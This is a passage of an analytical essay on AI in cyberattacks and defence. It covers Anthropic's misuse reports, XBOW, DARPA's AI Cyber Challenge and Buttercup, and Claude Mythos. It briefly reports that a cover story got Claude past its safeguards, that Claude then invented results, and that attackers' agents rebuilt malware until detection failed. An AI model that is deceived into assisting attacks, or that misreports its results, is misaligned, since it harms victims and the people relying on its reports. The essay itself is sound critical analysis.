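Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these instead of multiplying them so that a missing element wouldn't reduce the total to zero. Someone who builds working malware can therefore get a high score without having attacked anyone. The rise from 33% to 56% shows that the activity Anthropic caught had become more worrying, but it doesn't measure damage. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

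Their result on skill is more useful for judging the claim that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest. An unskilled attacker could ask Claude for nearly as much dangerous help as an expert could, although the score doesn't measure how often the help worked.

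Mishcon de Reya took the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious uses of AI. That may be right, but the figure measures how often phishing came up in these accounts, not how many phishing emails attackers sent. Fraudsters may instead have switched to an LLM with less supervision, since almost any LLM can write a convincing email.

Serious operations still used phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes Russian spies who automated it, from registering the web addresses to sending the emails and watching for victims. Their AI agents also monitored whether security products could detect their malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. That makes Beaumont's point about existing detections less reassuring.

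According to the same report, GTG-1002's methods had by then spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. Anyone could download software that reproduced much of what the group had needed experts to build. One French-speaking political activist used AI agents against European parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist ran the attacks for a month on stolen access keys, without paying for any of the AI. This is better evidence for the claim about skill than anything in the August 2025 report, though the activist is unlikely to have been a complete beginner. Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

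### Can Anthropic's account be trusted?

Nearly all this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which can see only the misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it. If so, the data understates what they do. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that Chinese state hackers had used a closely watched American model, and wondered whether they wanted to be noticed.

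Anthropic believes that attackers probably behave in similar ways across all the leading models. Google found something similar in its own records. Google Cloud reported that attackers were using its Gemini models to make existing stages of an attack more efficient, but hadn't developed fundamentally new attacks. In 2026 Google Cloud listed ways AI was changing attacks and put new, less-skilled attackers first. The pattern is evidently not limited to Claude, although both companies can miss what criminals do with models they run on their own machines.

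Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research firm Forrester, calls such disclosures marketing because they show customers that the vendor catches and stops abuse. But it argues that security teams should use them anyway, since only the model providers can see this activity. That is a good reason to read the reports, but not to accept every description in them. The admissions that a cover story fooled Claude, and that Claude then invented results, are more credible than words like "unprecedented" because they make the product look worse.

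The advice to buy or build AI defences deserves more caution. Anthropic, which sells a model for this purpose, gave that advice in November. Rajan and Sima had already drawn the same lesson from the August report, but none of the report's ten cases describes a company that used AI to stop an attack.

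## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

Phil Venables said in June 2025 that most attackers weren't using AI to find new vulnerabilities. People who look for vulnerabilities with permission had already been trying to use AI this way for more than a year, and Rajan and Sima interviewed several of them.

### Penetration testers and hackbots

Rob Ragan of Bishop Fox, a firm that sells penetration testing, appeared on the show on 4 April 2024. He and the hosts spent about 18 minutes discussing AI as a tool for testers, including its use in static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it. They then spent 21 minutes on how to test an LLM. The show notes contain no forecast from Ragan.

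Joseph Thacker is a bug bounty hunter, who earns money by reporting flaws to companies that have offered to pay for them. According to the AI Security Podcast notes of 5 April 2025, he described the limits of hackbots and thought that human hackers assisted by AI would probably outperform them, at least for now. This forecast favored his own profession, but he also had direct experience of the work.

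Within months, the start-up XBOW's AI penetration-testing tool became the first non-human to top the US leaderboard of bug hunters on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. It had reported 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation, a score that rises when a company accepts a report and falls when a report turns out to be invalid. The ranking therefore favours anyone who submits many correct reports, which gives software that tests many websites at once an advantage over a person who spends three months on one deep flaw. XBOW's success shows that a hackbot could find real flaws in companies' systems at scale, but not that it was better than human hackers on any one system. Thacker's forecast may still have been right about the harder work.

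Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the NYU professor who leads XBOW, attributes the result to how XBOW checks its findings. An LLM can propose a flaw, but conventional software with fixed rules determines whether it is real. He said he had given his audience good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". Nico Waisman, XBOW's CISO, is fairly modest about the HackerOne work. XBOW's *A Conversation with Nico Waisman* describes it as an early experiment that drew criticism, and presents the product as a way to extend what human teams can do.

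### The AI Cyber Challenge

Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, a security research company, appeared on 6 November 2025 to discuss a stricter test, a contest in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, challenged teams to build software that could find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. Prizes totalled more than $29 million, according to DARPA (2025). Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the 2025 final.

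In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the teams' code and the organisers' records. The seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 48 scored tasks from 24 real projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old flaws but newly written so that an LLM couldn't recall the answer from its training data. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs.

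| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw: an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on whether a code scanner's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If half of a team's submissions on a task were wrong, it lost 6% of its score for that task.

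This was a contest in defence, so its results are better evidence about finding and fixing flaws than about breaking in. Attackers have no use for patches, and it usually takes much more work to turn an input that crashes a program into an exploit that takes control of it.

### How Buttercup works

Brown's team called its system Buttercup. He said on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the designers split the task into five or six smaller problems and chose the best method for each, whether or not it involved AI.

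Buttercup looks for flaws mainly by fuzzing, a technique much older than LLMs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. This can take a long time because a complicated program rejects most random inputs before they reach much of its code. Buttercup uses an LLM to write scripts that generate more promising inputs for the fuzzer to start from.

A crash also verifies the flaw, since anyone can run the same input again and see the program fail. Brown said LLMs are good at claiming that a flaw exists, but that is much less useful than finding an input that causes a crash, which they are not good at doing just by looking at code. Buttercup then groups the crashes, because one flaw can cause many of them.

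Four LLM agents produce the patch. The first identifies the cause of the crash, the second chooses how to fix it, and the third writes the code. If an attempt fails, the fourth analyzes the failure and suggests a correction. Buttercup rebuilds the program with the patch, retries the crashing inputs, and runs the project's own tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Before submitting, it calculates the smallest set of patches that fixes all known crashes.

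The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones would be good enough if each problem was small and came with plenty of context.

### What the systems found, and what it cost

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that Buttercup alone found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, earning second place and $3 million.

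DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the headline figure of about $152 per task as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, so a single flaw could account for four submissions. Running Buttercup in the final cost $39,600 for computing and LLMs, or about $1,400 per flaw found and $2,100 per flaw patched. Companies sometimes pay far more than that for one good bug report. But these figures leave out the cost of building Buttercup, and each finalist had received $2 million to spend on its system in the last year alone.

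Trail of Bits has since released Buttercup as free software and made a version that runs on a laptop. Brown told OpenSSF that $100 of LLM use is enough for a demonstration in which Buttercup finds and patches a flaw. One chapter of his interview with Rajan and Sima puts the cost for a large company at over $100,000.

### Was AI the commodity?

Brown calls himself an AI skeptic, and at one point he expected the contest to rely too heavily on LLMs and fail. Instead the models wrote good patches far more often than he had predicted. He said this result should be discounted a little because the models had probably seen the open-source projects during training. Most of the code was therefore familiar to them, as a company's private code wouldn't be, even if the planted flaws were new.

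The lesson he stressed most on Rajan and Sima's show was that "AI was actually the commodity". All the teams could buy the same models, and the quality of everything else they built set them apart. This conclusion benefits a company that sells engineering expertise, but the contest records mostly support it. The table combines scores from Zhang and colleagues with spending figures from Trail of Bits.

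| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | LLM spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $631 |

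Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between the teams came from how reliably their systems kept running. Output from Buttercup and Theori's system fell partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, co-wrote the study, which to his credit attributes his team's lead to reliability rather than cleverer AI.

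The last column shows that teams that spent more on LLMs generally scored higher. This is only weak evidence against Brown, because a system that crashes on the second day also stops spending, so higher spending may be a result of reliability as much as a cause of success. 42-b3yond-6ug spent only $1,100 on LLMs but earned more points for proving flaws than Buttercup, which spent $21,100, because it relied on conventional fuzzing. LLMs seem to have mattered most for patches, where Brown says no good conventional tool exists.

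Calling LLMs a "commodity" is also a claim about what separated the contestants, not about whether they could have done as well without LLMs. No team tried to compete without them. Kim told OpenSSF that his team had been sceptical too, but changed its mind during the contest after adding LLMs to traditional methods.

### The tone changes in 2026

On 28 January 2026, Rajan and Sima made eight predictions, the first of which was a "capability plateau", with models getting "better but not different". On 5 March they discussed Claude Code Security, an Anthropic tool that finds and fixes flaws in code. Its announcement had caused shares in major security companies to fall 8%, which Sima thought was an overreaction. He called using AI for this work "a no-brainer" and pointed out that start-ups and open-source projects were already doing it.

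The 18 March episode was mainly about how to question vendors at the RSA Conference, but it included three minutes on whether AI-driven attacks were real. The hosts' answer isn't in the show notes. The next four minutes were about time to exploit, which had fallen from five months to two days, according to the notes.

A month later, a whole episode covered the subject. Paul, Weiss' *The Curious Case of Claude Mythos Preview* explains that on 7 April Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited number of partners access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. IBM's *Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser. The podcast's notes describe a 100-day window in which partners such as Palo Alto and CrowdStrike could patch critical flaws before a public release.

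Mythos also needed less expert help than earlier models. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, describes engineers with no particular security training who asked it to look for vulnerabilities overnight and had working exploits in the morning. The systems in DARPA's contest had needed years of expert engineering, and they only had to make a program fail to prove they had found a flaw.

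On 18 April Sima argued that this level of reasoning was not just hype, because early testers were finding zero-days with Mythos and also discovering intruders they had not noticed in their own networks. The notes don't include the testers' names, and finding an intruder takes a different skill from finding a flaw. Anthropic's documented exploits support his view better. Thoughtworks was more reserved and called the announcement an effective product launch as much as a security story.

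### Two days, or six hours?

The time-to-exploit figures came from the Zero Day Clock, a website built by Sergej Epp, the CISO of a security firm. According to *Before the Breach*, Epp got the idea after a weekend experiment. He had no professional background in vulnerability research, but he used AI models and basic scaffolding to find zero-days in major security projects in a few hours.

By April the podcast's notes put the clock's figure at under six hours, down from two days in March, without explaining either figure. The two figures may be different kinds of average, or a few fast attacks may have shifted a small sample. Either is more likely than attackers becoming eight times faster in a month. The mean and median can differ greatly here because some attackers use flaws that are years old.

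Even if it were perfectly accurate, the clock would leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, because it measures the time to the first attack. Recent figures also tend to make attackers look too fast, because slower attacks haven't happened yet. For example, figures from April 2026 could not include a flaw disclosed that January and first exploited a year later. The long-term fall in the time to exploitation may well be real, but the clock doesn't show whether attackers used AI.

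In April, the hosts advised patching in hours instead of days. According to the notes, the traditional 30-day cycle is dead. Patching that fast makes sense for a flaw criminals are already using, but a rushed patch can bring down the system it was supposed to protect, so a company needs a way to decide which flaws are that urgent.

Patching quickly can't help against a zero-day or a flaw in software that a supplier runs. For these cases, Rajan and Sima recommended assuming an attacker is already inside. They spent eleven minutes on this and on honeypots, which are decoy systems that no employee has any reason to touch, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, whatever flaw they used to get in. This advice depends less than any other in the episode on whether the six-hour figure is right.

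### The argument from smaller models

The April episode had a two-minute segment, headed "Hype vs. Reality", about George Hotz's comments on small models. Hotz is a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. The show notes don't include his comments or indicate whether the hosts agreed with them.

One of the most widely reported zero-days found by Mythos was in code that Niels Provos, a former head of security at Stripe, had written for the OpenBSD operating system 27 years earlier. Provos tested whether older models could also find zero-days with better software around them. Wilson reports in *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models* that they could, and that Provos's framework for directing them works extremely well. Cybersecurity Dive makes a similar case for the open-source systems from DARPA's contest, which cost far less to run than Mythos.

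This repeats Brown's argument, which weakens the claim that Mythos is unique. But if older models can find zero-days, restricting access to Mythos protects people less than Anthropic hoped, because attackers can use the older models too. Google's threat analysts have reported what they call the first AI-built zero-day used by real attackers, as Black Hills Information Security discussed on its podcast. Mythos still seems to let less skilled people find zero-days, since Provos is an expert and Anthropic's overnight testers weren't.

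### Fixing what AI finds

By June 2026 almost every CISO was asking whether AI had changed the actual numbers, according to SafeBreach's *The Mythos Hype Index* (2026). In SD Times' *Anthropic's Mythos Project and AI Vulnerabilities*, Jaya Baloo of the security company AISLE suggests that defenders were already struggling with the number of vulnerabilities, and that AI has exposed this problem more than worsened it. But AI also makes it easy to submit reports that somebody then has to assess. In a May episode of Rajan's podcast, Nick Reva of DoorDash described the "Claude Kiddie", who has AI write a sophisticated-looking bug report and then argues with the staff who judge it.

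Handling genuine flaws also takes time, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. In DARPA's contest, the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but those patches only had to pass the organisers' checks. Outside the contest, a maintainer has to read the patch, trust it and release it, and then every user has to install it.
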